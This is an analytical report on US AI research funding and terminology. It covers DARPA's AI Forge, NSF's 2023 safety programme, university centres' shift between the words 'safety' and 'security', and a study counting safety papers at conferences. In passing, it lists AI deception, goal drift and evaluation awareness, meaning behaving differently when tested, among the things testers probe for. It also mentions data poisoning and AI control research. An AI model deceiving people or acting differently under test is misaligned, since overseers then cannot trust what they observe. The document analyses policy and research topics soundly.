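Most current interpretability methods identify features of a model that correlate with a decision. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms cause the decision, so that an operator can predict what the model will do under stress. It also wants ways to trace, without access to the model's internals, failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, and to explain why an agent (a system that plans and acts over many steps) did what it did. Another challenge is to automate explanations without producing fluent but false ones.

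The fifth challenge is how to check scientific results from AI systems that know more than the experts who have to judge those results. This seems a poor fit for interpretability, and the organisers apparently came to agree. For the second cycle they moved it to a new fourth area, AI assurance, which concerns the evidence that justifies trusting a system.

DARPA wants AI control research to provide strong evidence that today's models behave in bounded, auditable and reliable ways, and to lay the groundwork for meaningful human control over more capable future systems.

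The robustness area would be familiar to anyone who had followed the subject since the days of spam filters. The first challenge is poisoned training data, one of the two kinds of attack that Barreno and colleagues described in 2006. DARPA assumes that nobody can vouch for data collected from the whole internet, and asks for models that tolerate some poisoned data. Other challenges concern attackers, including AI systems, that probe a system repeatedly and adapt. Another concerns groups of cooperating agents in which an enemy has taken over some members. The last concerns measurements that officials could trust when deciding whether to deploy a system.

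The remaining robustness challenge concerns systems that keep learning while in use, which an enemy could slowly corrupt through the data they learn from. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make the systems secure. It has therefore already answered whether a military system should learn this way at all, a question many safety researchers would have wanted to study. A research group could accept DARPA's position without changing its technical work, but its research question would be narrower than before.

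DARPA promised to update the list every six months. By the autumn of 2026 it had shrunk from 15 challenges to nine, including a new one in the control area on AI systems that carry out research and development autonomously. A sponsor that revises its questions twice a year and pays for 12 months at a time has more influence over topics than one that makes a four-year award.

### The words of the June report

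DARPA did not use the word "safety" in its June report. The closest word was "unsafe", which it used once, about an agent's misuse of its tools. "Security" appears 22 times as a separate word, "reliable" nine times and "trustworthy" three times.

Fourteen of the report's 22 uses of "security" are in the phrase "national security", which describes the purpose of the research. Four of the other eight are in the robustness area. Only a few uses concern protecting AI systems from attack, so counting every use of the word would make the programme look much more like computer security than it is.

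"Trustworthy" is also no longer used as it was in NIST's 2023 texts. DARPA used it twice to describe scientific results and once in saying that an operator should not assume an agent is trustworthy. "Reliable" often replaced it, as in DARPA's wish for AI systems "as secure and reliable as they are capable". "Fairness" and "bias" do not appear.

DARPA's 16-page document about AI failures in life-or-death situations never uses the word "safety", even in the common engineering phrase "safety-critical". It uses "mission-critical" and "high-stakes" instead. The word is hard to avoid on this subject, so the omission was probably deliberate, though not necessarily ordered from above. DARPA has its own vocabulary, and it also knew which words the White House disliked.

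They were much less careful about the technical terms of alignment research:

- **Goal misspecification.** The training objective fails to capture what people actually want.
- **Goal misgeneralization.** DARPA's description is of a learned ability that works in training and fails badly in a new situation.
- **Internal misalignment.** An agent's learned goals differ from its operator's intentions.
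- **Scalable oversight.** This means supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer fully check. DARPA mentions it in connection with AI-generated science.
- **Deception and goal drift.** Both are on DARPA's list of things that testers should probe for.
- **Evaluation awareness.** A capable system may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

These terms come from the part of the field that is hardest to present as defence against hostile actors. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2025 task list for CAISI left almost no room for this work. A year later DARPA and NSF, with CAISI's guidance, gave it a third of a national programme. Alignment researchers could submit existing work to AI Forge with few changes beyond the introduction.

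Some terms changed meaning when DARPA adopted them. Alignment researchers normally use "goal misgeneralization" for a system that stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. DARPA used it for a system whose abilities break down, which is closer to the older problem of robustness to unfamiliar conditions. DARPA also defined AI control as building systems that "reliably execute human intent". Many researchers would call that alignment, a word DARPA used only inside "misalignment". Elsewhere it referred to "operator intent", and never to human values. The difference hardly matters for much of the mathematics, since a method for making a model follow instructions works whoever gives them, but it matters a good deal to researchers who study whose instructions a system ought to follow.

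### Beside the call of 2023

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme of 2023 is the natural comparison, because NSF sponsored both and aimed both at university researchers.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | AI Forge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | NSF, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | DARPA and NSF, with CAISI and military and intelligence agencies |
| Size and length of award | Up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four | $750,000 to $3 million or more in DARPA's plan; at most $1.5 million in the first cycle; 12 months |
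| Proposals per institution | No limit | One per cycle |
| Restriction on project leaders | No employees of the two philanthropies | US citizens and permanent residents only |
| Attacks by adversaries | Out of scope | One of three areas in June |
| Settings named | Health care, criminal justice, finance, autonomous systems | Warfighting, intelligence, scientific discovery |
| The word "safety" | In the required headings of every proposal | Absent from the June report |

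NSF and DARPA differ much more in vocabulary than in topic. The two-paragraph summary of NSF's 2023 call uses "safety" nine times and never uses "security". The call invited research on "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models", which is interpretability. It also asked for methods to monitor systems for unexpected behaviour, and its examples of silent failure included reporting unjustified confidence and "competently achieving unintended objectives". The second example describes goal misgeneralization better than DARPA's own description does. Under "control", DARPA likewise asks for models that recognise the limits of their competence.

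NSF had already listed interpretability and much of control under the word "safety". The addition was adversarial robustness, which NSF had excluded in 2023.

Several of the 2023 teams could have applied to AI Forge with modest changes to their projects. Harvard's award was for mathematical assurance that generative AI systems, as NSF put it, "will not stray from their intended behavior", which is close to DARPA's definition of control. UCLA and the University of Illinois received funding to verify that text-generating systems obey safety constraints. Most of their project would also fit under control, but NSF expected it to "prevent bias and discrimination" and to align AI with human values and societal norms as well. DARPA's report does not include those aims. If the team applied to AI Forge, it could keep its algorithms but would have to drop part of its justification and possibly some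 of its test cases.

NSF also changed its position on safety research that makes AI more capable. In 2023 it refused projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance. It evidently shared the worry behind *Safetywashing*. In 2026 Erwin Gianchandani, the NSF official responsible for technology partnerships, said that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. DARPA hypothesizes that research in the three areas will speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. A project that made a model both more capable and easier to control would have needed careful wording in 2023 but would be an attractive entry now.

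The length of the awards may matter as much as the wording of the funding calls. At the first-cycle cap, AI Forge pays up to four times as much per year as the largest awards of 2023, but its awards end after 12 months, too soon for a doctoral student to finish a degree. Few groups can start a new line of research and demonstrate results in that time, so the likely winners are teams that already have a working method. Funded projects will then resemble the teams' earlier papers even if the sponsors wanted something new, so the resemblance is weak evidence that sponsors change only labels. The larger effect on topics might come later, when groups choose what to prepare for the next cycle.

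NSF has archived the 2023 programme and gives no reason on the archived page, but the programme had reached its planned end before President Trump returned to office. The call had only two deadlines, the second in January 2024, and its $20 million covered only the fiscal years 2023 and 2024. The new administration instead affected the choice of what to fund next. In 2023 NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, had called safety "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI", and a reader then might reasonably have expected the next joint programme to use the word "safety" too.

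### NSF's money for security

NSF's cybersecurity research programme, Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC), presumably filled the gap left by the exclusion of adversaries in 2023, since groups seeking NSF funding for work on attacks against machine learning would have had good reason to apply there. NSF says SaTC remains active but, as it announced in July 2025, no longer takes proposals on education.

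SaTC used the word "security" before, during and after the Biden administration. A robustness group with SaTC funding that described its work as "AI safety" on its web page in 2024 may therefore have had reasons other than the federal government's influence. If the page says "AI security" now, the group may simply have returned to the wording of its grants. The 2023 safety awards and the SaTC awards therefore need to be treated separately in any comparison over time, even when both paid for work on robustness.

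NSF now sends proposals on teaching to CyberAICorps, a scholarship programme formerly called CyberCorps. Since 2001 the programme has supported cybersecurity students who agree to work for the government afterwards for at least as long as their scholarship lasted. For 2026, NSF renamed it and widened it to cover both the use of AI in cyber defence and the security of AI systems. NSF planned to support up to 25 projects a year, with at most $2.5 million for each scholarship programme and $500,000 for each project to improve teaching.

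NSF's list of the first winners includes Arizona State, Augusta, Michigan Technological and Old Dominion universities and the New Jersey Institute of Technology, whose project is titled "Secure Computing with AI". Here cybersecurity departments took on AI, whereas in other cases AI laboratories had taken on security. A new "AI security" degree may therefore come from people who have taught network defence for twenty years and never called their work AI safety.

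Arizona State and Augusta had also shared in the 2023 safety awards, which funded research on learning algorithms and on the assessment of autonomous systems. Their 2026 cyber awards pay for scholarships and training, and the people involved probably have little to do with the 2023 projects. Evidence about whole universities can therefore suggest that research groups changed their label from "safety" to "cyber" when none did.

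### Rewording for a sponsor

Climate research offers a measurable example of federally funded scientists changing their wording. Grist, a nonprofit climate news organisation, counted the NSF grants that used particular terms in their titles or abstracts each year. "Climate change" appeared in 889 grants in 2023 and 148 in 2025. Grist reports a 77% fall, but its counts give 83%. The lower figure may have a different starting year, since Grist's chart of climate terms measures change from 2021. Mentions of "extreme weather" rose over the same period.

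The fall could have happened because NSF staff approved fewer climate grants, because applicants left the phrase out, or both. A search of awards cannot separate these causes, because it misses proposals that NSF rejected and those that researchers decided not to write. The rise of a near-synonym is the best sign in the data that some of the same work continued under another name.

Interviews with the researchers support that reading. Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, told Grist that he now writes "weather extremes" or "weather variability" in proposals, and that studies clearly about climate change still get approved if they avoid the phrase. He resisted at first but gave in because a grant could decide whether a graduate student was paid. Late in the Biden administration, his team promised in a proposal to consult a diverse group of farmers. After the change of administration,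 NSF liked the project but asked the team to change this to "all American farmers." The team agreed without changing the research, and NSF approved the grant in April 2025.

At the Agriculture Department, managers told research staff to avoid more than 100 words and phrases in contracts and agreements. Ethan Roberts, a union president there, said a study of how weather affects a crop disease could become a study of the disease alone, which he described as "just changing the focus". But dropping the question of what causes an outbreak narrows the study, even if the scientist still collects the same data.

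A label adopted for one administration can also put a project at risk under the next. A second Agriculture Department scientist described a project on growing plants without soil that had little to do with climate. Staff had labelled it climate research to satisfy the Biden administration, and DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, cancelled it along with everything else under that label. A robustness group that wrote "safety" in 2023 only because NSF required it was in a similar position, and had the most to gain from changing the word quickly.

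Researchers do not always return to an old label when the sponsor changes. Austin Becker, who studies ports at the University of Rhode Island, replaced "climate" with "coastal resilience" during Trump's first term and kept the new phrase through the Biden years. If AI groups do the same, they may not return to "safety" even after the term stops being a political problem, and its absence would then no longer be evidence that they were following a funder.

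AI researchers have had an easier time than climate scientists in at least one respect. Climate scientists have to hide their subject because the administration opposes much of what they study. The administration wants more AI research, including on most of the topics that used to come under safety, so a robustness group only has to drop the word "safety". AI researchers probably found the change less painful as a result, and perhaps made it with less thought.

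In August 2026, *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* (Deng, 2026) reported that 55 major research universities had admitted 15% fewer doctoral students than a year earlier. The White House had also proposed a rule to give political appointees more power over grants and align research with the administration's priorities, including AI. Under such a rule, applicants would have to consider political appointees as well as scientific reviewers.

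Many researchers were looking for private money instead. Peter Stone, who heads the school of computing at the University of Texas at Austin, was approaching Lockheed Martin, Honda Motor and several foundations. He still had no sponsor for a study of how self-driving cars in one fleet could make roads safer by learning from each other's mistakes. NSF had paid for several projects on safer autonomous vehicles and robots in 2023. A group that has to please several sponsors with different preferences has less reason to adopt any one government's vocabulary.

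Grist's published figures cover climate, energy, pollution and diversity, not AI, and its method would need changes to track the term "AI safety". NSF told applicants to its 2023 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme to begin their titles with "SLES", and it also required a "Safety Plan". A search for "safety" would therefore show a peak in 2023 and 2024 that came largely from one programme, followed by a drop that would have happened whoever won the election. The likely substitutes, such as "reliable", "robust" and "assurance", were already common in engineering, so a rise in any of them would be hard to interpret. Universities also receive AI Forge money as subcontracts from Riverside Research, so those projects may never appear in NSF's own list of awards.

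Tracking individual researchers would work better than counting words. The names of the lead researchers on the eleven projects of October 2023 are public, as are the abstracts of their later NSF awards. Comparing those abstracts with the 2023 projects could show which researchers still write "safety", and whether those who stopped are still working on the same problem.

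## What university groups called themselves before and after 2025

A group's name and statement of purpose are easier to trace than its grants, because the group publishes both and anyone can compare old and new versions. Both are also meant for a wider audience than a grant proposal, which researchers write for one sponsor. Researchers choose a name for students, donors, journalists and colleagues as well as sponsors, and they expect to keep it when sponsors change.

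The sample consists of six US university groups that study whether AI systems are safe, secure or trustworthy. All six had their present names before President Trump returned to office, and dated descriptions of their work exist from before and after his return. Berkeley has the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which works on alignment, and the AI Security Initiative, which works on policy and standards. Carnegie Mellon has the AI Measurement Science & Engineering centre (AIMSEC) and the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). Stanford has the Center for AI Safety, and the University of Maryland runs the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) with George Washington and Morgan State universities.

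These prominent groups have very different sponsors and are not a random sample. They include no single-professor robustness laboratories or student AI safety societies, which could probably change their names more easily than a large centre could.

None of the six groups changed its name, and no US university laboratory appears to have replaced "safety" with "security" in its title, as Britain's AI Safety Institute did in February 2025. This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that universities take their vocabulary from their sponsors, because Stanford's centre is the only one of the six with "safety" in its name. Two of the others already had "security", and three had neither word.

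| Group | Stated purpose, 2024 or earlier | Stated purpose or role, 2026 | Main sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | "Safe and trustworthy" AI that society can adopt | AI that is "safe, trustworthy, and beneficial for humanity" | Companies, DARPA, NSF, philanthropies |
| CHAI, Berkeley | "Provably beneficial systems" | The same | Philanthropies |
| AI Security Initiative, Berkeley | Standards for "safe, responsible" AI | "AI risk management in the public interest" | Foundations and other donors |
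| AIMSEC, Carnegie Mellon | Helping developers to "engineer safe AI systems" | "Reliable, resilient, and trustworthy" AI | NIST |
| AISIRT, Carnegie Mellon | "Safe and effective" development and use of AI | Reviewing reports of AI flaws and arranging their disclosure | Defense and Homeland Security departments |
| TRAILS, Maryland and partners | AI driven by ethics, human rights and marginalised communities | The same | NSF and NIST |

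### The name "AI safety" at Stanford

The Stanford Center for AI Safety sells memberships to companies, and its brochures for them show how it described itself before and after 2025. In the 2024 brochure, *Affiliates Program*, the centre's professors promised rigorous techniques for building "safe and trustworthy AI systems" to help society adopt them. In the *Executive Overview*, issued in February 2026, the centre's mission was to make AI "safe, trustworthy, and beneficial for humanity", and the sentence no longer mentioned adoption. Federal officials had made the opposite change, removing "trustworthy" and adding adoption.

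The text did not adopt "security" either. In 2024 it used "secure" and "security" once each, in descriptions of one professor's work on navigation and another's on international law. The 2026 overview contains neither word. In September 2026, "security" appeared once on the Stanford Center for AI Safety's home page, in a line about conventional software and hardware.

The centre's topics changed more than its name. In 2024 it listed three: formal techniques (such as mathematical proof), learning and control, and transparency. Adversarial robustness came under formal techniques and fairness under transparency. The 2026 overview lists five, including "foundation model safety", which covers alignment, the risks of large language models and their robustness to hostile inputs. Human oversight of AI also has its own heading. The faculty now included Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who had helped build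 tests of how safely chatbots deal with mental health. None of the four explanations of the first relabeling would lead us to expect a centre to keep its label while its topics broadened. The most likely cause is the rise of chat models, which would have affected Stanford under either president.

Sanmi Koyejo, a member of the centre, runs Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, the group in the sample most like a robustness laboratory. The centre described his work as fairness and robustness in 2024, and as fairness, robustness and privacy in 2026.

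Stanford probably lost little by keeping the name. Its sponsors include DARPA and NSF, but also Ford, Siemens, IBM, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. Companies pay between $50,000 and $300,000 a year for membership. The centre tells them that a connection with its AI safety work will show customers and regulators that they take responsible AI seriously, so the word "safety" is part of what they are buying. Keeping the word to please corporate members would be following sponsors as much as dropping it to please DARPA.

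### Safety and security side by side at Berkeley

CHAI depends even less on federal funding. Open Philanthropy gave it a founding grant of $5,555,550 in August 2016, according to the funder's page *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it more than $17.1 million, according to *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement. In January 2026 CHAI named its sponsors as Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California research institute.

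CHAI's stated goal is to redirect AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". This sentence appeared in Partnership on AI's *Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)* in November 2024, and CHAI was still using it in June 2026. It contains neither "safety" nor "security", so CHAI had no term to replace.

CHAI, however, uses "AI safety" for its subject. In the call for its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), it asked for posters "on AI safety" and suggested fifteen areas, including value alignment, interpretability, formal verification, ethics and the societal effects of AI. The list omits security and adversarial robustness, though a researcher who studies jailbreaks could have submitted a poster under "LLM safety and guardrails". CHAI is an alignment group, so its keeping the old term is consistent with both the conviction explanation and the claim that only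 robustness work was ever security research. Because philanthropists fund CHAI, its choice is weak evidence of what a group would do with a federal grant at risk.

Berkeley has also had a group with "AI security" in its name since 2019, when the term was rarely disputed in Washington. The AI Security Initiative probably got its name from being part of the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, but its subject is much broader. *An Eye on the Future*, the center's annual report for 2023, describes the initiative's job as shaping standards for "safe, responsible" AI. Its main publications that year were a classification of the properties that make AI trustworthy, by its director Jessica Newman, and guidance on managing the risks of general-purpose models, by a team under Anthony Barrett. Both were closer to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework than to research on attacks, and NIST added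 Newman's classification to its online collection of resources.

In early 2026 UC Berkeley advertised for a new head of the initiative. *Program Director, AI Security Initiative* describes a group that advances "AI risk management in the public interest" and pays attention to "the structures of power" in which people build and use AI. The group's name would have made it easy to adopt the administration's preferred terms, but Berkeley did not do so. The director must raise money from foundations and large donors, who may well prefer the older language. One of them gave $600,000 for a fellowship programme that the initiative hosts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of California at Berkeley*.

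The same advertisement lists representing Berkeley in NIST's consortium and writing op-eds as duties of the director, though NIST's amended terms for members would make it awkward to do both. A search for "AI security" in university names would wrongly count this initiative as a sign of the new vocabulary, because its name is six years older than the policy.

### Groups that federal agencies pay for

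If groups adopt their sponsors' language, the effect should be clearest at AIMSEC, because NIST created it. When Carnegie Mellon University announced the centre in September 2024, with $6 million from NIST, it said the work would help developers "consistently engineer safe AI systems". It listed safety, security, privacy and fairness among the qualities to measure. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, also used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from President Biden's order.

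By January 2026 AIMSEC was promising "reliable, resilient, and trustworthy" systems. The word "safe" came after these three, in a phrase about "safe and effective deployment", and fairness was not among the goals. NIST had begun to write of "effective and reliable AI systems" about seven months earlier. It was still funding the centre, since AIMSEC told its researchers how to acknowledge the NIST award in papers.

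This is the only change in the sample in the same direction as the government's, but it is rather weak evidence of government steering. The 2024 announcement was a press release for a Biden cabinet member's visit and quoted a Democratic congresswoman on equity, while the 2026 text addresses possible partners. AIMSEC also kept "trustworthy" while NIST was removing the word from its own documents. The name "measurement science" was acceptable to both administrations, so nobody had a reason to replace it.

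AIMSEC's news pages also use "AI security" in its older sense, which is easy to mistake for the second relabeling. In July 2026 AIMSEC ran the headline "Fredrikson Earns Test of Time Award for AI Security". The award was for a 2016 paper by Matt Fredrikson and colleagues on how deep learning fails under attack, which the centre credits with helping to found adversarial machine learning. The paper had been security research from the beginning, and the award came from EuroS&P, a conference on computer security and privacy.

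AISIRT, Carnegie Mellon's other group, had "security" in its name from its founding in November 2023. It belongs to the university's Software Engineering Institute, which has run a national centre for computer emergencies since 1988. Its sponsors were in the Defense and Homeland Security departments, according to Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) reports that the founders decided in the summer of 2023 that they needed such a team. That was before Biden signed his order on AI in October.

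Although the team's name refers to security, Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, uses "safe" or "safety" six times, including once in the title of Biden's order, which the team was meant to support. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, from July 2026, uses neither word. It describes FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can report a flaw in an AI system and send the report to developers, government agencies or the Software Engineering Institute. AISIRT helps review the reports that reach the institute and, where necessary, arrange disclosure to all the affected companies.

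The two texts cover different subjects, so we shouldn't make much of the count. Still, AISIRT is a good example of a group whose first relabeling changed only its publicity. It was already doing security work under a security name when, in 2023, the university's publicity added the adjective the federal government then favoured. The team therefore didn't need a new name when that adjective went out of use.

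TRAILS kept its language about ethics and marginalized communities after the 2025 policy shift, which makes it the strongest counterexample to the idea that groups simply follow their funders. NSF and NIST gave it $20 million, and in May 2024 it said it wanted ethics, human rights and the views of communities "whose voices have previously been marginalized" to drive the practice of AI. The same sentence was on its Maryland website in February 2026 and in George Washington University's *On a Mission* in March. TRAILS also still described trustworthy AI as AI that people see as "accountable, responsible, and unbiased", a year after NIST removed "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from consortium members.

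Keeping those words carried some risk, since DOGE cancelled an Agriculture Department project over its climate label. The researchers at TRAILS may have kept their language because they meant it, because they thought a public retreat would lose them the trust of the communities they study, or because they simply hadn't edited the website. TRAILS is evidence about words such as "human rights" and "marginalized", but not about how firmly robustness researchers held to the term "AI safety", which TRAILS had never used for its work.

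### New centres

Universities founded some new centres after the policy shift, but the names they chose were not quite "AI security".

In 2025 Auburn University opened the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Engineering (full name from GovTech's *Auburn Research Center to Expand AI and Cybersecurity Work*). Its director, Gerry Dozier, divides the field into "SecureAI", which protects AI systems from attack, "CyberAI", which uses AI to defend computers, and a hybrid of the two. He said in the university's *Auburn Engineering research center combines expertise in artificial intelligence, cybersecurity* that his department had worked on both for years. Auburn therefore had a security group expanding into AI, and the new name did not replace a "safety" label.

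Virginia State University's centre for AI and cybersecurity, announced in 2026 with $1.03 million, is similar. CyberMaterial (2026), a cybersecurity newsletter, reports that researchers will use AI to detect attacks on factories and other industrial systems, and that the centre is meant to train students for cybersecurity jobs. The centre's work mostly uses AI for defence, and the newsletter does not mention research on whether AI systems can themselves withstand attacks.

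Texas A&M used language closer to the federal government's. In April 2026 its government-relations office had a web page headed "AI National Security Institute", which described the university's defence partnerships, its corps of cadets and a new supercomputer. Such offices make a university's case to politicians, so the page may describe an ambition more than a working institute. Either way, "national security" on the page refers to the purpose of the research, as it did in most of DARPA's uses of the phrase.

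The Center for Frontier AI Security (2025), whose name best fits the shift from "safety" to "security", is not a university group. It opened in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2025 to bring AI into national security work, and people from Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business attended the launch, along with academics. The two university groups in the sample with "AI security" in their names adopted those names in 2019 and 2023, before the policy shift. Universities seem to have used the phrase more readily while the government was saying "safety" than afterward, though there are too few cases to be sure.

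### What universities told the White House

On 6 February 2025, the White House science office asked for suggestions for the new administration's AI Action Plan, naming academia first among the groups it hoped to hear from (Federal Register, 2025). The deadline was 15 March, a month after Vice President Vance's Paris speech. NITRD, the federal office that handled the replies, published 10,068 of them in *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* (2025). NITRD wrote that the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance".

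Three groups of Stanford scholars, led by the university's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), jointly set out four priorities in Stanford HAI's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information* (2025). The first was "open innovation as a strategic advantage for U.S. competitiveness", followed by American leadership in science, "evidence-based AI policy that protects Americans without stifling innovation", and expertise within government. The words "safety" and "security" do not appear in any of the four, though the third could easily cover both.

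Stanford's Center for AI Safety lists HAI as an affiliate. Within a year, one part of the university was telling the White House about competitiveness while another was offering companies an association with AI safety. The two groups were made up of mostly different people asking for different things, and each used the word most likely to persuade its readers.

The Association of American Universities, which represents large research universities, asked for "a focused initiative to accelerate AI for [scientific] discovery" as its "overarching recommendation" (Hourihan, 2025, *Comments in response to 90 FR 9088*). The association's members include Virginia and Wisconsin-Madison, which both won NSF safety awards in 2023. It speaks for every department, so it is bound to favour a request that benefits chemists and astronomers as well as computer scientists. It may therefore not have been making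 a political calculation when it left safety out of the top of the letter.

The American Council on Education led a joint letter from about thirty higher-education associations. EDUCAUSE's *Trump AI Action Plan Input* (2025) summarises their priorities as student learning, the running of universities and preparation for work, with a warning about "privacy and security pitfalls". "Security" here presumably means the protection of students' and universities' data. The copy published by AACRAO (2025), the association of university registrars, opens with thanks for Trump's January order and credits it with a promise that burdensome requirements will not hamper innovation. The associations used the wording of the government's description of the Action Plan but left out "private sector" before "innovation", so the promise seems to cover universities too.

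The joint letter shows the most obvious adjustment to the new government. Six months earlier, Carnegie Mellon's president had stood with Biden's Commerce Secretary and spoken of "trustworthy deployment". Universities' representatives in Washington adapt to whoever is in office, and this time they did so within eight weeks of the inauguration. But they rarely speak for a single laboratory. George Mason University replied through the AI-in-Gov Council, a partnership with seven technology companies, in *Response to RFI*. Aiken, Allen and colleagues (2025) wrote *CRA's Response to the Request for Information* for the Computing Research Association, as a committee of professors from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Maryland, Illinois and many other universities.

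Organizations outside universities used this vocabulary too. Just Security, a law and policy journal, compared replies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and others. It described all of them as advice on advancing American leadership "without stifling innovation", a phrase the Stanford scholars also used. If nearly everyone who wrote to the White House chose the same words, the words reflect the occasion and are poor evidence of what any author thought about safety.

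In its finished plan, the White House asked for research on interpretability, control and robustness, although none of the three university submissions had put those subjects first. Robustness researchers still benefited from the consultation.

### Why names are weak evidence

Names change slowly. The administration took more than four months to rename AISI and another year to rename the consortium, even though it disliked the word "safety" and could make the changes by announcement. A university centre has to consider donors, deans and former students, and TRAILS would presumably need three universities to agree. A name still in use in 2026 could change in 2027.

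The text under a group's name can also be older than the document's date. Stanford's overview of February 2026 lists the next annual meeting as 22 September 2025, so somebody had updated the cover but not all of the text inside. A mission sentence may be unchanged because somebody decided to keep it, or only because nobody had looked at it.

Six groups are too few to estimate how often such groups changed their names. If three in ten of all such US groups had done so, a random sample of six would still include no renamed group about 12% of the time. This sample was not random, and it could include only groups that still existed in 2026, so it misses any that lost their funding and closed. It provides only one case for studying the change from "safety" to "security", Stanford.

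University groups can adopt new terms in their grants without renaming themselves. In October 2025, Wenyao Xu and his colleagues at the University at Buffalo won $500,000 from NSF for a training programme called "Secure Agentic AI for Advanced Manufacturing". Hairston (2026) reports in *UB trains future AI, cybersecurity and advanced manufacturing workforce* that the programme builds on an earlier one in cybersecurity for manufacturing and will teach 54 students to build AI agents with safeguards that keep machines trustworthy. Much of this work could have been called "safety" in 2023, but the team used "secure" in the grant's title, and no laboratory had to change its name.

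## What conference papers show about the research itself

A research group's papers show what its members study more accurately than its name or grant proposals do. Computer scientists publish much of their work at annual conferences, which post the title and abstract of every accepted paper, so anyone can sort several years of research by subject.

*Whose Safety?* (November 2026), by Mírian Silva, a fellow at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, examines all 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing and three cover the ethics of AI. Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, but their yearly counts also show how the subjects of safety research changed.

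### How Silva and Oduro sorted the papers

Silva and Oduro classified papers by writing definitions and having language models apply them in two stages. A keyword search would have misfiled many papers, because "alignment" can mean lining up two images and "bias" can be a statistical term.

In the first stage, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability, or general machine learning. It was told to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because the second stage could remove papers but not add them back. It kept 8,374 papers and classed 3,172 of them as safety. In the second stage, a variant of the same model, given instructions of about 4,100 words, judged whether safety or ethics was each paper's main goal, an equal goal or a side note. Removing the side-note papers left 2,182 safety papers and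 4,226 ethics papers. The model also assigned each paper to a narrower topic, such as interpretability or red-teaming.

The definition of safety came from the frameworks that leading AI companies publish. It covers research on "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Because the system must be highly capable, adversarial robustness counts as safety when the target is a large language model or an agent, but as reliability when it is a narrow image-recognition model. A professor who fooled image classifiers in 2020 and jailbroke chatbots in 2024 would look like a newcomer to safety, although both projects were about attacks.

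Because the models applied a definition, the counts reflect what papers are about rather than which term they use. A jailbreak paper belongs in the safety class whether its title contains "safety", "security" or neither, so the total would hardly have changed even if every robustness group in the United States had switched from one word to the other.

The separation isn't perfect, because the models are given only abstracts, which authors write to present their work in a certain light. If a team deleted the one sentence connecting its robustness method to dangerous AI, the second model might classify safety as a minor topic and exclude the paper, even though the experiments were the same.

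To check the sorting, Silva and Oduro reran both stages on samples with Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough, but most papers pass that test, so chance alone would produce a good deal of agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.46 on that test but 0.83 on the broad topic groups, which matter most for tracking a change of subject.

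One of the two researchers then judged all 131 disagreements and sided with the original model in 96. That model did worst in the first stage, where the researcher sided with it in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, it had kept papers it should have dropped. Nobody checked the papers on which the two models agreed, so any errors they shared went undetected. The totals could therefore be off by a fair amount, but hardly by enough to explain the growth below.

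### From understanding models to attacking and constraining them

Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, when the count went from 160 to 580. In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers. Silva and Oduro report the topic groups only as yearly percentages, but multiplying these by the yearly totals gives rough counts.

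| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 (56%) | about 417 (33%) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 6 (18%) | about 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations (theory of how ideal agents behave) | 6 (18%) | about 8 (1%) |

Interpretability's share of papers fell even though its number of papers grew about twentyfold. The 2020 percentages are also sensitive to small changes, because a single paper accounted for three percentage points that year.

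The second group of topics covers more than "attack and defence". Of its 1,206 papers over the six years, 398 are "capability control" papers, all of them about alignment training. Red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards together account for 673 papers, or 31% of all safety papers. That is a better estimate of how much of this research researchers could reasonably call "AI security".

The shift began before the government changed its vocabulary. If about 770 of the 1,206 papers date from 2025, the other 436 or so appeared between 2020 and 2024. They made up nearly half of the 900 safety papers at these conferences in those years, so much of the research was already about attacking, defending or constraining models while the government still had an AI Safety Institute.

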